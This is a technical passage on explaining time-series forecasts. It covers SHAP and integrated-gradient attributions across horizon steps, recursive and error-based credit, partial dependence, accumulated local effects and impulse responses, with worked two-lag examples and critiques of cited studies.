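A full set of attributions quickly becomes large. Nixtla, which publishes the forecasting library NeuralForecast, explains a 12-month forecast of airline passengers made from 24 months of data. Each horizon step has 109 attributions, for a total of 1,308: 48 per step for the past values and the flags that mark them as available, 24 for a covariate known only up to the present, 36 for a trend known over both past and future months, and 1 for a static input. The library's default method is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from an all-zero input to the actual one. It also offers sampled Shapley values, which are slower. With both methods, the attributions for each horizon step add up to that step's forecast minus its baseline.

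For every forecast step, the trend has an attribution for each of the 12 future months, so a user can check whether the forecast for month 1 depends on the trend's value in month 12. A forecast could sensibly depend on a later holiday, because people shop ahead of holidays. Some models can't depend on later values, such as the Temporal Fusion Transformer that Shin and colleagues trained, which uses inputs only up to the step it is forecasting.

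When a model forecasts a range, the library can compute separate attributions for the median, the lower bound and the upper bound. Subtracting the lower bound's attributions from the upper bound's gives each input's contribution to the width of the range. An input may have no effect on the median and still account for much of the uncertainty.

*NVExplain* (2026) also links past inputs to individual horizon steps, but it does so by analysing how the model's internal representations change over time.

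Users often combine the attributions in the grid to fit them on one chart. Shin and colleagues explained their Transformer's 12-step forecasts as a whole and summed each variable's attributions over the 15 input steps. Their chart shows that a high carbon price lowers forecast emissions, but not whether it does so within five years or only decades later.

### Recursive forecasts

In direct forecasting, all the credit goes to observed values and known covariates. In recursive forecasting, later steps also use the model's own earlier forecasts as inputs, so the user has to decide whether those forecasts should receive credit.

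In the two-lag example, the latest value is 1, the previous value is 2 and the first forecast is 1.2. For the second step, the first forecast replaces the latest value and the latest value replaces the previous one, so the second forecast is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.02. With mean replacement, SHAP applied to these immediate inputs gives 0.72 to the first forecast and 0.30 to the latest value.

The first forecast itself comes from observed data. Writing $L$ for the latest value and $P$ for the previous one, and substituting the formula for the first forecast, gives

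$$0.6\,(0.6L+0.3P)+0.3L=0.66L+0.18P$$

Tracing the second forecast back to observed data therefore attributes 0.66 to the latest value and 0.36 to the previous one. The first forecast's 0.72 is split equally between these two lags because each contributed half of that forecast.

| Horizon step | Forecast | Credit to latest value | Credit to previous value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
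| 2 | 1.020 | 0.660 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.576 | 0.396 |

The latest value gets more credit at the second step because it affects that forecast both directly and through the first forecast. With conditional imputation, its credit instead falls from 0.214 to 0.171, and the previous value's credit falls from 0.986 to 0.849.

From the third step on, both immediate inputs are forecasts, so attributing the result to them credits no observed value. Such attributions can help a developer check the one-step rule, but someone who wants to know which data led to the forecast needs attributions traced back to the observed values.

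For a nonlinear model, passing credit back in proportion can give the wrong answer. Suppose the first forecast is the sum of two lags with values 1 and 3, and the second forecast is the amount by which the first exceeds 3. The second forecast is 1, which a proportional split divides into 0.25 and 0.75. But if either lag is replaced by 0, the first forecast no longer exceeds 3 and the second is 0, so each lag's Shapley value is 0.5. To compute these values, the user has to run the whole recursion for every coalition of observed inputs, and each run provides that coalition's payoffs for all horizon steps.

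Tracing matters even more when a covariate acts at every step. Suppose a model forecasts emissions as 0.9 × the preceding emissions minus the carbon price, with both variables measured from their means. Emissions start at their mean, and the price stays one unit above its mean. The fifth-step forecast is −4.10. Attributing it to the immediate inputs assigns −1.00 to the current price and −3.10 to lagged emissions, although lagged emissions are low only because of earlier prices. Tracing the forecast back through the earlier steps attributes the whole −4.10 to the price.

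In the XGBoost model of Shin and colleagues, lagged emissions ranked above the carbon price. They computed SHAP with reported emissions in the lag columns, but after the first steps of a trajectory the model uses its own predictions there. The attributions therefore explain single steps and leave out the carbon price's effect through earlier forecasts. Single-step and recursive forecasts can differ greatly in accuracy. On the same inputs, a linear model had an R² of 0.988 when it predicted one step from reported lags, but 0.710 when it ran recursively.

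### Closed forms for linear models

Linear forecasters need no sampling of coalitions, thanks to the rule that multiplies each lag's coefficient by its deviation from the mean. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, prove this rule for autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own lags, with any fixed replacement value:

$$\phi_w=\beta_w\,(y_{t-w}-y^{*}_{t-w})$$

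where $\beta_w$ is the coefficient of lag $w$ and $y^{*}_{t-w}$ is its replacement value. The proof does not cover conditional imputation, where the replacement depends on the lags kept.

The formula also covers later horizon steps if the user first works out each lag's total weight. For the two-lag forecaster, a matrix power does this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\hat y_{t+h}\\ \hat y_{t+h-1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}^{h}\begin{pmatrix}y_t\\ y_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}$$

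Here $y_t$ is the latest value, and the top row of the matrix power contains the two weights, which are 0.66 and 0.18 for $h=2$. The weight on $y_t$ at step $h$ is also the model's impulse response, the effect of a one-unit shock $h$ steps later.

A vector autoregression forecasts several series from one another's lags, with a matrix of coefficients $A_w$ for each lag $w$. For the forecast of series $k$, the attribution to series $i$ at lag $w$ is the entry of $A_w$ in row $k$ and column $i$, times the deviation of series $i$ from its replacement value. The same rule applies to covariates, with their own coefficients. The formula Villani and colleagues print uses only the diagonal entries of $A_w$, which describe how each series affects its own forecast.

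Villani and colleagues also give formulas for models with moving-average terms, which forecast from recent shocks, the gaps between past values and their forecasts. These formulas are unreliable because the proof replaces each shock with the change from one value to the next, which is correct only if each forecast repeats the preceding value. For example, the proof turns the forecast 0.5 × latest shock into 0.5 × latest value − 0.5 × previous value. In this model, the latest shock is actually the latest value minus 0.5 × the previous shock, and each earlier shock expands in the same way. The correct weights on the latest value and those before it are therefore 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the coefficient rule applies to these weights.

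### The time-consistent variant

Villani and colleagues also propose a way to spread each variable's credit over the input window without making every cell a player. It comes from the theory of games that unfold over time, where partners who agree on a division of profits may later leave if their remaining share becomes too small, and a schedule of payments can give them a reason to stay throughout. Inputs can't leave a forecast, so that reason for a schedule doesn't apply, but the schedule can still assign credit to time steps.

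The calculation has three parts:

1. Treat each whole variable as a player and compute its Shapley value $\phi(0,i)$.
2. Fix the oldest time step of all variables at its observed values and recompute the Shapley values for the rest of the window, which gives $\phi(1,i)$. Repeat with the two oldest steps fixed, and so on until nothing is left to withhold.
3. Credit variable $i$ at each step with the fall in its remaining value, $\phi(t,i)-\phi(t+1,i)$.

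Each variable's credits add up to $\phi(0,i)$. With $N$ variables and $W$ time steps, the method uses $W\times 2^N$ coalitions, compared with $2^{WN}$ for cells. For the Jena weather data, that is 393,216 coalitions instead of about 10¹⁰¹.

The time-consistent method needs less computation because it reveals time steps only in chronological order. In the two-lag example with mean replacement, this doesn't change the result, and each lag still receives 0.6. The results differ if a model adds 6 units only when both lags are high. The ordinary Shapley value then assigns 3 to each lag, while the time-consistent method assigns 0 to the previous value and 6 to the latest, because the previous value always enters first and adds nothing on its own.

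Villani and colleagues compared the method with a version of Kernel SHAP on household electricity data, using a small LSTM with a window of 10 steps. The time-consistent values covered a larger range and jumped at different places depending on the time step. The two methods also disagreed about which forecasts had large attributions. Villani and colleagues interpret the value at the oldest step as a variable's overall importance. That interpretation fits the remaining total $\phi(t,i)$ better than the credit for one step, so part of the difference may come from comparing totals with single-step credits. Villani and colleagues do not conclude which method is better.

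They also sum credit across successive forecasts to find events with lasting effects. In the two-lag example, the observation 1 receives 0.6 as the latest value and 0.3 one step later as the previous value, for a total of 0.9. On the electricity data, the summed credit linked separate surges in use to meters in different rooms. As with horizon steps, an observation that raises one forecast and lowers the next can have a total near zero.

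### Crediting inputs for lower error

An input can have a large effect on a forecast and make it worse. To measure whether inputs helped, Zhao and colleagues use the negative squared error as the payoff for each horizon step $h$:

$$v_h(S)=-\bigl(y_{t+h}-\hat y_{t+h}(S)\bigr)^2$$

Here $\hat y_{t+h}(S)$ is the forecast with only the inputs in $S$ kept, and $y_{t+h}$ is the realised outcome, so users can compute the attributions only after the outcome is known. The attributions add up to the reduction in squared error relative to a forecast with every input withheld.

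In the two-lag example, the first forecast is 1.2 whatever happens next, and each lag's attribution to it is 0.6. The credit for accuracy depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Squared error of baseline (0) | Squared error of forecast (1.2) | Reduction | Credit to each lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.09 | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.81 | −0.72 | −0.36 |

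For a linear forecaster with fixed replacement values, the two kinds of credit have a simple relation. Let $q_c$ be the attribution of input $c$ to the forecast, $\hat y_\varnothing$ the baseline and $\hat y_N$ the full forecast. Expanding the square and splitting each pair's joint effect equally gives

$$\phi_c=q_c\,(2y-\hat y_\varnothing-\hat y_N)$$

The term in brackets is the same for every input, so the outcome rescales all the attributions by the same factor and may reverse their signs. An input that raised the forecast receives positive credit only if the outcome is above the midpoint between the baseline and the forecast.

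Averaging the error attributions over many windows shows which inputs usually reduce the error. For the two-lag series with mean replacement, the average credit is 0.514 for the latest value and 0.244 for the previous one, which together account for the fall in error variance from 1 to 0.241. The latest value gets 68% of the credit and the previous value 32%, compared with 55% and 45% when conditional estimates replace the withheld lags.

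### Horizon profiles on real data

Zhao and colleagues summarise a variable's importance at each horizon step with a profile $D_i(h)$, the average absolute credit of variable $i$ at step $h$ over the cells of the input window, the forecasts and the target series. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative credits from cancelling, but it counts harmful inputs as important. In simulated data where an input's effect shrank by 15% at each step, the profile followed that decline.

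Zhao and colleagues then computed profiles for their LSTM, Transformer and DLinear models of the Jena weather, an electrical transformer (ETTh1) and daily exchange rates. Each model forecast 24 steps from 24 past steps, again numbered from 0 for the oldest. To see how soon the ranking of variables settled, they added up the credit from the first horizon step onward and found the step at which the ranking came close to the final one and stayed close.

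| Data | Model | Variable with most credit | Centre of credit in the window | Step at which the ranking settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jena | LSTM | Potential temperature | 12.5 | 16 |
| Jena | Transformer | Potential temperature | 11.9 | 17 |
| Jena | DLinear | Air density | 11.4 | 2 |
| ETTh1 | LSTM | Oil temperature | 12.6 | 5 |
| ETTh1 | Transformer | Oil temperature | 13.0 | 1 |
| ETTh1 | DLinear | Oil temperature | 12.2 | 1 |
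| Exchange rates | LSTM | Australian rate | 14.3 | 1 |
| Exchange rates | Transformer | Australian rate | 11.5 | 4 |
| Exchange rates | DLinear | Australian rate | 11.5 | 4 |

Most models showed little preference for recent inputs, with attribution centres close to the middle of the window, at 11.5. No architecture consistently favoured recent inputs more than the others did. The LSTM had the latest centre on the weather and exchange-rate data, and the Transformer had it on ETTh1. The exchange-rate LSTM showed the clearest preference, with a centre of 14.3, but this fell by 3.0 steps, to near the middle of the window, when Zhao and colleagues used conditional imputation.

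The top variable's importance rose and fell over the forecast, so the first step is a poor guide to the later ones. For the two neural networks on the Jena data, the ranking of variables was still changing more than halfway through the forecast. These results come from single training runs.

Using the forecast instead of the squared error as the payoff had little effect on the average timing. It moved the centres by at most 0.3 steps and changed the top variable in only one of the nine cases. For linear models, we would expect this from the formula above, because the outcome rescales all of a forecast's attributions by the same factor.

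### Training data and new forecasts

Many users fit a model once and compute SHAP values on its training data. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, compare this with a procedure that reproduces how the model would have been used at the time. For each month, they train a random forest on the data up to that point, forecast US consumer price inflation three months ahead, and compute SHAP values for that forecast alone. They then average the absolute values over all months.

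They ran both procedures on real-time data, which contain the figures available when each forecast would have been made, and on revised data, which contain the figures as they stand today. PCE inflation, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, is based on personal consumption expenditures.

| Predictor | Revised data, training | Revised data, new forecasts | Real-time data, training | Real-time data, new forecasts |
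|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current consumer price inflation | 0.331 | 0.223 | 0.761 | 0.834 |
| Payroll growth | 0.600 | 0.214 | 0.655 | 0.332 |
| PCE inflation | 0.546 | 0.778 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.012 | 0.072 | 0.025 | 0.107 |

With revised data, payroll growth ranks first on the training data and third on new forecasts. With real-time data, the unemployment rate is about four times as important on new forecasts as on the training data. Overfitting may explain some of these differences, but the month-by-month models also had less training data, and their baselines changed as new months arrived.

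The difference in PCE inflation's importance on new forecasts, 0.778 against 0.039, is a separate effect of data revisions. Agyekum and Obese suggest that the first published figures are too unreliable for the model to use. But they report revisions to annual PCE inflation of up to 11.1 percentage points, which is implausibly large for ordinary revisions. Comparing index values with different base years could produce such jumps. The forest's typical error rose only from 0.896 with revised data to 0.917 with real-time data, which is possible because the two inflation measures contain similar information.

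Computing SHAP values on new forecasts still does not show whether a predictor improved them. Suppose a linear model assigns a coefficient of 0.2 to a column of pure noise with variance 1, because the noise happened to correlate with the target during training. The column's average absolute attribution to the forecast is 0.16 on both training data and new data. Attributing the squared error instead shows that the column lowers it by an average of 0.04 on the training data but raises it by 0.04 on new data. Only the error attribution on new data reveals that the column makes forecasts worse. In the inflation study, repeating the current inflation rate gave a typical real-time error of 0.809, lower than the forest's, so even the forest's most important predictors did not make it a good forecaster.

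Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) measure each predictor's contribution to the loss on new data, and these contributions add up exactly to that loss. An earlier version of their paper, *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, also has separate measures of a predictor's importance to forecasts on training data and on new data.

### Error credit for UK price data

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, apply error-based credit to forecasts of UK inflation 1 to 24 months ahead. They combine a forecast based on past inflation, one based on economic indicators and one on tens of thousands of individual prices collected each month. The payoff is the percentage reduction in the combination's mean absolute error from adding the price-based forecast.

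The players are five groups of inputs to the price-based forecast: the share of prices that did not change, the middle of the distribution of price changes, its upper part, its lower part, and indicators for the month. For each of the 32 possible coalitions, Chen, Gao and colleagues retrain the price-based model on only that coalition's inputs and combine the forecasts again. This avoids imputation, but the result describes what the inputs contribute to the whole forecasting procedure rather than explaining one fixed model.

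| Group | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unchanged prices | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Middle of the distribution | −0.78 | 0.68 |
| Upper part | −0.20 | 0.77 |
| Lower part | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Month indicators | 0.24 | 1.04 |

These figures are averages over the 24 horizons. The contributions for 2020–2024 add up to a 2.91% reduction in error, while those for the earlier period add up to a small increase. The other two forecasts already account for the season, so the month indicators' credit comes from using them together with the price data.

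The share of unchanged prices had an average effect on forecast error close to zero in 2020–2024 because it increased the error at short horizons and reduced it at the longest ones. The lower part of the distribution reduced the error most at 11 to 14 months and increased it at longer horizons. A user who saw only the averages might drop the share of unchanged prices from every forecast, including the long-range ones it improved. But the evidence for any single horizon is limited, since each period covers only five years and the total gain in 2020–2024 varied from −4.2% at 17 months to 9.5% at 21 months.

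## Partial dependence for lags, calendar variables and inputs known in advance

An attribution divides up a forecast that a model has already made. It does not show how the forecast would change if yesterday's demand had been higher or if tomorrow turned out warmer. Partial dependence shows this, averaged over many input windows. For a forecaster, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose an input and the time steps at which to change it, such as lag 1 or the temperature forecast for the next 24 hours.
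2. Choose a grid of values that covers most of the input's observed range.
3. Write one grid value into every window and leave the other inputs as observed.
4. Recalculate any inputs computed from the changed one, such as rolling means.
5. Run the model on every altered window and average the forecasts separately for each horizon step.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other grid values.

This gives one curve for each horizon step, computed with the usual partial dependence formula using the forecast for that step as the model's output. *Interpretable machine learning for time-to-event prediction in medicine and healthcare* (2023) defines the same average for survival models, with a separate curve for each future time.

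Step 4 matters for models like those in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev, 2022), which were applied to 29 large US stocks. Their basic inputs are the latest day's variance and the average variance over the past 5 and 22 trading days, including the latest day. If a linear model gave these inputs coefficients of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, raising the latest day's variance by 1 would raise the forecast by 0.4 + 0.3/5 + 0.2/22 ≈ 0.47. Leaving the averages unchanged would give an increase of only 0.4.

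### One lag, several lags or a whole future path

In the two-lag example, a user who raises the latest value by one unit can leave the previous value alone, raise it by one unit too, or set it to 6/7 of the latest value, which is the usual relation between them. The table gives the slope of each resulting line at the first three horizon steps.

| Change | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
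| Latest value only | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.576 |
| Both values by the same amount | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.774 |
| Latest value, with the previous value following | 0.857 | 0.814 | 0.746 |

The first row describes a sudden jump. The second describes a series that has been higher for a while, which is closer to what a planner means by "if demand were higher". The third compares typical windows with a high latest value to typical windows with a low one. It mixes the effects of the two lags, so it can attribute an effect to an input the model doesn't use, as conditional imputation can.

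If a network subtracts each window's mean and adds it back to the forecast, raising every lag in the window by 1 raises the forecast by exactly 1, whatever the network has learned. Changing the lags is therefore informative about such a network only if part of the window stays fixed.

For covariates known in advance, the analyst must also choose which future steps to change. Raising the temperature forecast only for 15:00 represents a brief hot spell, while raising it for all 24 hours represents a warmer day. Setting every hour to 20 degrees removes the difference between day and night, whereas adding 2 degrees to every hour preserves it. With such a shift, the horizontal axis of the plot shows the number of degrees added. If the model also receives past temperatures, changing only the future ones creates a jump in temperature where the forecast begins.

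Calendar variables can be changed in fewer realistic ways. A holiday flag should change for a whole day, because no real holiday lasts one hour. Setting the hour to 15:00 throughout a 24-hour forecast would create an impossible day, so it makes more sense to change the hour at one horizon step and read off the forecast for that step. Even then, the new hour may conflict with the most recent lags, for example if they come from the middle of the night.

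### Electricity prices with TabPFN-TS

*From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN-TS, which applies a foundation model for ordinary tables to time series. Prior Labs' notebook *Interpreting Time-Series Forecasts with TabPFN-TS* computes partial dependence for this model with a built-in function, using 360 hourly German electricity prices from January 2012. The model uses one week of prices to forecast the next 24 hours. It also uses calendar, trend and seasonal columns and two covariates known in advance: a forecast of electricity demand from the grid operator Amprion and a forecast of combined solar and wind generation.

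The notebook plots the average price forecast against each covariate, the hour and the weekday. Forecast prices rise with demand and fall with renewable supply, as expected. The function varies the hour directly from 0 to 23, so every value is a real hour. But the model also receives seasonal columns that it detects automatically. If these still follow the actual time of day when the function changes the hour, the plot may understate the daily pattern.

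Prior Labs also computes SHAP values for groups of inputs in several forecast windows. On 21 January, a Saturday, the demand forecast lowered the price forecast considerably. Demand is usually low on Saturdays, so this result fits the rising partial dependence curve.

The curves average only three forecast windows, and bands around them show how much the windows differ. Three separate weeks of history do not fit into 15 days, so the windows overlap and the bands probably understate the uncertainty. The notebook does not specify whether the function changes a covariate in one future hour or in all 24. The effect of changing one hour would look much smaller when averaged over the day. It also matters whether the function changes the past week's values, because TabPFN-TS learns the relation between demand and price from those rows. Overwriting those values with a constant would erase the relation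 the plot is supposed to show.

### Combinations that the series never produces

Computing partial dependence at a latest value of 3 means setting the latest value to 3 in every window, including those with a previous value of −2. After a −2, the two-lag series has an expected next value of −1.71 with a standard deviation of 0.515, so a 3 would be about nine standard deviations away, which in practice never happens. Less extreme mismatches are common. If the values are normally distributed, only about 6% of windows have a previous value within two conditional standard deviations of the value expected given a latest value of 3, so nearly all the forecasts averaged at that point come from implausible windows.

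This is harmless for the two-lag forecaster. When the latest value is 3 and the previous value is −2, it forecasts 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−2) = 1.2. The slope for the latest value is 0.6 whatever the previous value is, so the implausible windows give the same slope as the plausible ones.

A decision tree has no such fixed slope. It assigns every input to one of its final groups, called leaves, and forecasts the average outcome of the training windows in that leaf. An impossible pair of lags still falls into some leaf, so its forecast is an average over windows with quite different lag values. A neural network's forecasts vary smoothly across such pairs, but training did little to constrain them.

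Apley (2016) demonstrated both problems in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, using two inputs that nearly always move together. The outcome was the first input plus the square of the second. A tree with 100 leaves, fitted to 200 observations, gave a partial dependence curve for the first input that was much too high at the low end, because the curve there relied on pairs with a low first input and a high second input, where there were no data.

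Apley then added noise to the outcome and fitted a small neural network to 50 simulated datasets. The network explained about 97% of the variance, close to the best possible, yet many of its partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Good accuracy on real windows therefore does not guarantee accurate curves, because the curves also use the model's predictions for windows unlike the real ones, which that accuracy does not measure.

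These curves misrepresented the process that generated the data but described the fitted models correctly. As with SHAP, the right method depends on whether the user wants to explain the model or the data. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, note that a model's behaviour outside its training data can be of interest. To learn how demand depends on its own past, the user needs a method that keeps the model's inputs close to real windows.

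### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley proposed in the same paper and later published with Jingyu Zhu, change each window's input only slightly. The user divides the input's range into intervals with boundaries $z_0, z_1, \ldots, z_K$, usually so that each contains about the same number of windows. For each window, the model runs twice, with the input at the lower and then the upper boundary of the interval it already falls in. The user averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the one containing $a$:

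$$ALE_j(a)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(a)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_j^{(i)}\in I_k}\Bigl[f\bigl(z_k,x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)-f\bigl(z_{k-1},x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)\Bigr]-c$$

Here $I_k$ is the interval from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$, $n_k$ is the number of windows in it, $k(a)$ is the interval containing $a$, and the constant $c$ makes the curve average zero over the data.

In the two-lag example, every difference for the latest value is 0.6 times the width of the interval, so the curve has slope 0.6. The previous value stays the same in both runs, so its contribution cancels. ALE therefore avoids impossible windows without attributing one lag's effect to another. In Apley's simulations, the ALE curves stayed close to the true effects for the tree and for all 50 neural networks. ALE also takes less computation, because it needs only two runs per window however many intervals there are, while partial dependence with 50 grid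 points needs 50.

Zdravković (2025), in *On the global feature importance for interpretable and trustworthy heat demand forecasting*, compared the two methods on an XGBoost model of a district heating substation in Niš, Serbia. The model received outdoor temperature from a sensor at the substation and from a nearby weather station. The partial dependence of heat demand on the substation's reading fell as the temperature rose, then turned upwards with a spike at about 13 degrees, while the ALE curve kept falling.

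Zdravković suggests that nonlinear effects or interactions may explain the spike. Impossible inputs could also have caused it, because partial dependence changes one temperature reading and leaves the other unchanged. The paper's abstract states that none of its methods introduces unrealistic values, but this is incorrect for partial dependence.

ALE also has limits with lags. Changing one value is realistic only if the change is small compared with that value's standard deviation given the others. For two values with a correlation of 0.996 and variance 1, this standard deviation is 0.09. If the values are normally distributed and the user chooses 20 intervals, even the narrowest intervals are 0.13 wide. Using more intervals would leave fewer windows in each and make the curve noisier. ALE also doesn't correct inputs that the user forgets to recalculate, and it offers no advantage for a holiday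 flag, which cannot change by a small amount.

The height of an ALE curve is also harder to interpret than its slope. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) note in *iPDP* that when features are strongly correlated, the effect cannot be interpreted across intervals. For a temperature lag, the differences at the low end come from winter windows and those at the high end come from summer windows. The curve joins them, although no single window could move from one end to the other.

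Interactions make partial dependence and ALE produce different curves even when a model is correct everywhere. Apley discusses this for the product of two correlated inputs. If a model forecasts latest × previous value in the two-lag series, partial dependence for the latest value is flat because the previous value averages 0. ALE at $a$ uses only windows where the latest value is near $a$, and in those windows the previous value averages 0.857$a$. The ALE slope is therefore 0.857$a$, which gives the parabola 0.43($a^2$ − 1). Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and recommends plotting both inputs together.

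### Partial dependence and impulse responses

Economists have long described how a disturbance spreads through a series with an impulse response. *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines it as the difference between two forecasts, one with a shock of a given size and one without:

$$IR_h(\delta)=E\bigl[y_{t+h}\mid \text{shock } \delta \text{ at } t\bigr]-E\bigl[y_{t+h}\mid \text{no shock}\bigr]$$

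In the two-lag example, a shock of 1 raises the latest value by 1 and doesn't change the previous value, which was already fixed when the shock occurred. The responses, 0.6, 0.66 and then 0.576, therefore equal the partial dependence slopes for the latest value.

The match does not extend to older lags. The partial dependence slope for the previous value is 0.3 at the first step. But a shock of 1 to the previous value would also have raised the latest value by 0.6, so its full effect on the next forecast is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.66. A user who reads 0.3 as the full effect of a shock two steps ago misses more than half of it.

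For nonlinear models, the partial dependence slope and the average response to a small shock can differ even for the latest value. Suppose a model forecasts the latest value if it has the same sign as the previous one, and 0 otherwise. In the two-lag series, with normally distributed values, the signs agree in 83% of windows. A small shock to the latest value changes the forecast by the same amount in those windows and has no effect in the others, so the average response is 0.83. Partial dependence sets the latest value to the same number in every window, and the previous value has the opposite sign in half of them, so the slope is only 0.5. The ALE slope, averaged over the data, is 0.83 because ALE pairs each latest value with previous values that occur alongside it in the data.

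At later horizon steps, feeding forecasts back into the model can also give a different result from an impulse response, which averages over the shocks that may arrive in the meantime. Suppose a model reacts only to values above 1, and its forecast for the next step is 0.9. The model will not react to that forecast when it is fed back in, although the actual value will often exceed 1. *Impulse Response Analysis of Structural Nonlinear Time Series Models* (2023) finds no practical closed formula for impulse responses in nonlinear models and computes them by iterating the model forward.

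The response can also depend on the sign and size of the shock and on the state of the economy. *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions and Local Projections* (2023) warns that linearising a nonlinear model produces responses that ignore the current environment. *Impulse response estimation via flexible local projections* (2022) uses ensembles of trees to estimate the response at each horizon directly. With this method, the estimated effect of US government spending on the economy was larger in recessions than in expansions, but only for contractionary shocks. A partial dependence curve for spending would average recessions and expansions together.

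With several series, a shock may move more than one at once, whereas partial dependence changes one and holds the rest fixed. García-García and colleagues give the example of a scenario with sustained high inflation, zero interest rates and zero unemployment, for which a model would still produce a forecast. They recommend restricting such scenarios to combinations that respect historical correlations. Economists also make further assumptions to identify the shock, so a partial dependence curve does not estimate the effect of a policy.

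### Averages that hide seasons and regimes

Suppose a demand model relies on lag 24, the demand at the same hour on the previous day. Its prediction rises by 0.8 per unit of lag 24 on most days, but by only 0.1 on Saturdays and Mondays, when one of the two days is a working day and the other is not. The partial dependence plot averages these slopes to (5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1)/7 = 0.6, which doesn't match any day of the week. Individual curves coloured by day of the week would show the two groups.

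The heat demand model in Niš is a more extreme case. Heat delivered at the same hour on the previous day improved the trees' fit more than any other input, according to XGBoost's own measure, yet its partial dependence curve was mostly flat. Zdravković found that the individual curves behind it varied widely, so the flat average did not mean the model ignored the lag. The ALE curve was also flat, because ALE averages over windows too. Separate plots by hour or outdoor temperature might reveal when the lag matters. Muschalik and colleagues mention methods that find such groups automatically by clustering individual curves with similar shapes.

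A SHAP dependence plot shows each forecast as a separate point, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Liu and colleagues show that, for marginal Shapley values, partial dependence shows only an input's own effect, while the SHAP value also includes an equal share of every joint effect involving that input.

One of their examples, applied to the two-lag series, is the model $L + 2LP$, where $L$ is the latest value and $P$ the previous one. The partial dependence at $L = a$ is $a$, a straight line, and the SHAP value of $L$ is $L + LP - 0.86$. With a latest value of 1, the SHAP value is 0.14 if the previous value is 0 and 2.14 if it is 2. The interaction causes this vertical spread when SHAP values are plotted against $L$. The SHAP points as a whole bend upwards because high values tend to follow high values, while the partial dependence plot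 stays straight.

Vertical spread can appear even without interaction. With conditional imputation, the latest value's attribution in the ordinary two-lag forecaster is 0.73$L$ − 0.26$P$, so windows with the same latest value get different attributions if their $P$ differs, although the model is purely additive. The trend through the points has a slope of 0.51 instead of 0.6. With mean replacement, all the points lie on the line 0.6$L$.

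The software can introduce errors too. Liu and colleagues prove that the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which XGBoost and LightGBM use, can give different SHAP values for two trees with identical predictions when the inputs are correlated. Friedman's fast partial dependence method for trees relies on the same approximation. FastPD, the algorithm Liu and colleagues propose, computes the averages over the background data exactly, and its running time grows with the number of background windows plus the number of explained windows instead of their product. For other models, Raykar and colleagues offer partial dependence and SHAP dependence plots averaged over a chosen part of the forecast horizon, but these plots describe their surrogate model, not the original forecaster.

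### Reading a plot of lagged temperatures

Ahmed and Güneyli plotted partial dependence for their neural network, which forecasts Baghdad's maximum temperature one day ahead from 30 days of data. The forecast rises almost linearly with the previous day's smoothed maximum and falls slightly as the temperature anomaly two days back increases. They interpret the first curve as persistence, since one hot day usually follows another, and the second as a possible return to normal after a spike.

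The first curve shows that the network's forecasts follow recent temperatures, but it does not separate day-to-day persistence from the season. Most of the variation in daily maxima is between winter and summer, so a high value on the previous day mainly indicates that it is summer. To draw the curve, the procedure also puts summer values into January windows whose other temperatures remain cold. A rule that repeats the last value would give a straight rising line too. Ahmed and Güneyli compared their network with three other neural networks but not with that rule, so neither the plot nor the accuracy figures show how much the network improves on it.

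The falling curve has at least one other explanation. Take the forecaster 1.2 × latest value − 0.3 × previous value. The partial dependence slope for the previous value is −0.3, but the formula can also be written as

$$1.2L-0.3P=0.9L+0.3\,(L-P)$$

This model forecasts momentum, in which part of the latest change continues, rather than a return to normal after a spike. With the latest value held fixed, a higher previous value means that the temperature has been falling, so the model forecasts a further fall. A negative slope for lag 2 does not mean that hot days lead to cooler ones. In a series that follows this rule, the temperature two days after a day one degree above normal is still 0.81 degrees above normal on average.

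Each plot also changes only one of the network's overlapping temperature inputs. Raising a given day's temperature in every column that depends on it would give a more reliable slope.

### Models that change over time

Some forecasters update themselves with every new observation, so a partial dependence plot soon goes out of date. Recomputing it from scratch after every update would mean running the model on all stored windows each time. Muschalik and colleagues designed incremental partial dependence plots (iPDP) to avoid this. When a new window arrives, the method computes only that window's individual curve and blends it into the existing plot:

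$$\widehat{PD}_t(k)=(1-\alpha)\,\widehat{PD}_{t-1}(k)+\alpha\,f_t\bigl(\tilde a_{t,k},\,x^{(t)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

Here $f_t$ is the current model, $\tilde a_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th grid value within the input's recent range, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly old curves lose weight. The method updates the plotted grid points with the same kind of weighted average, so the plot follows the input when its range shifts. A correction factor removes the effect of starting from zero.

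In one test, Muschalik and colleagues reversed the direction of an input's effect on the outcome. iPDP showed the slope changing from positive to negative, but a running permutation importance score could not show that the direction had changed.

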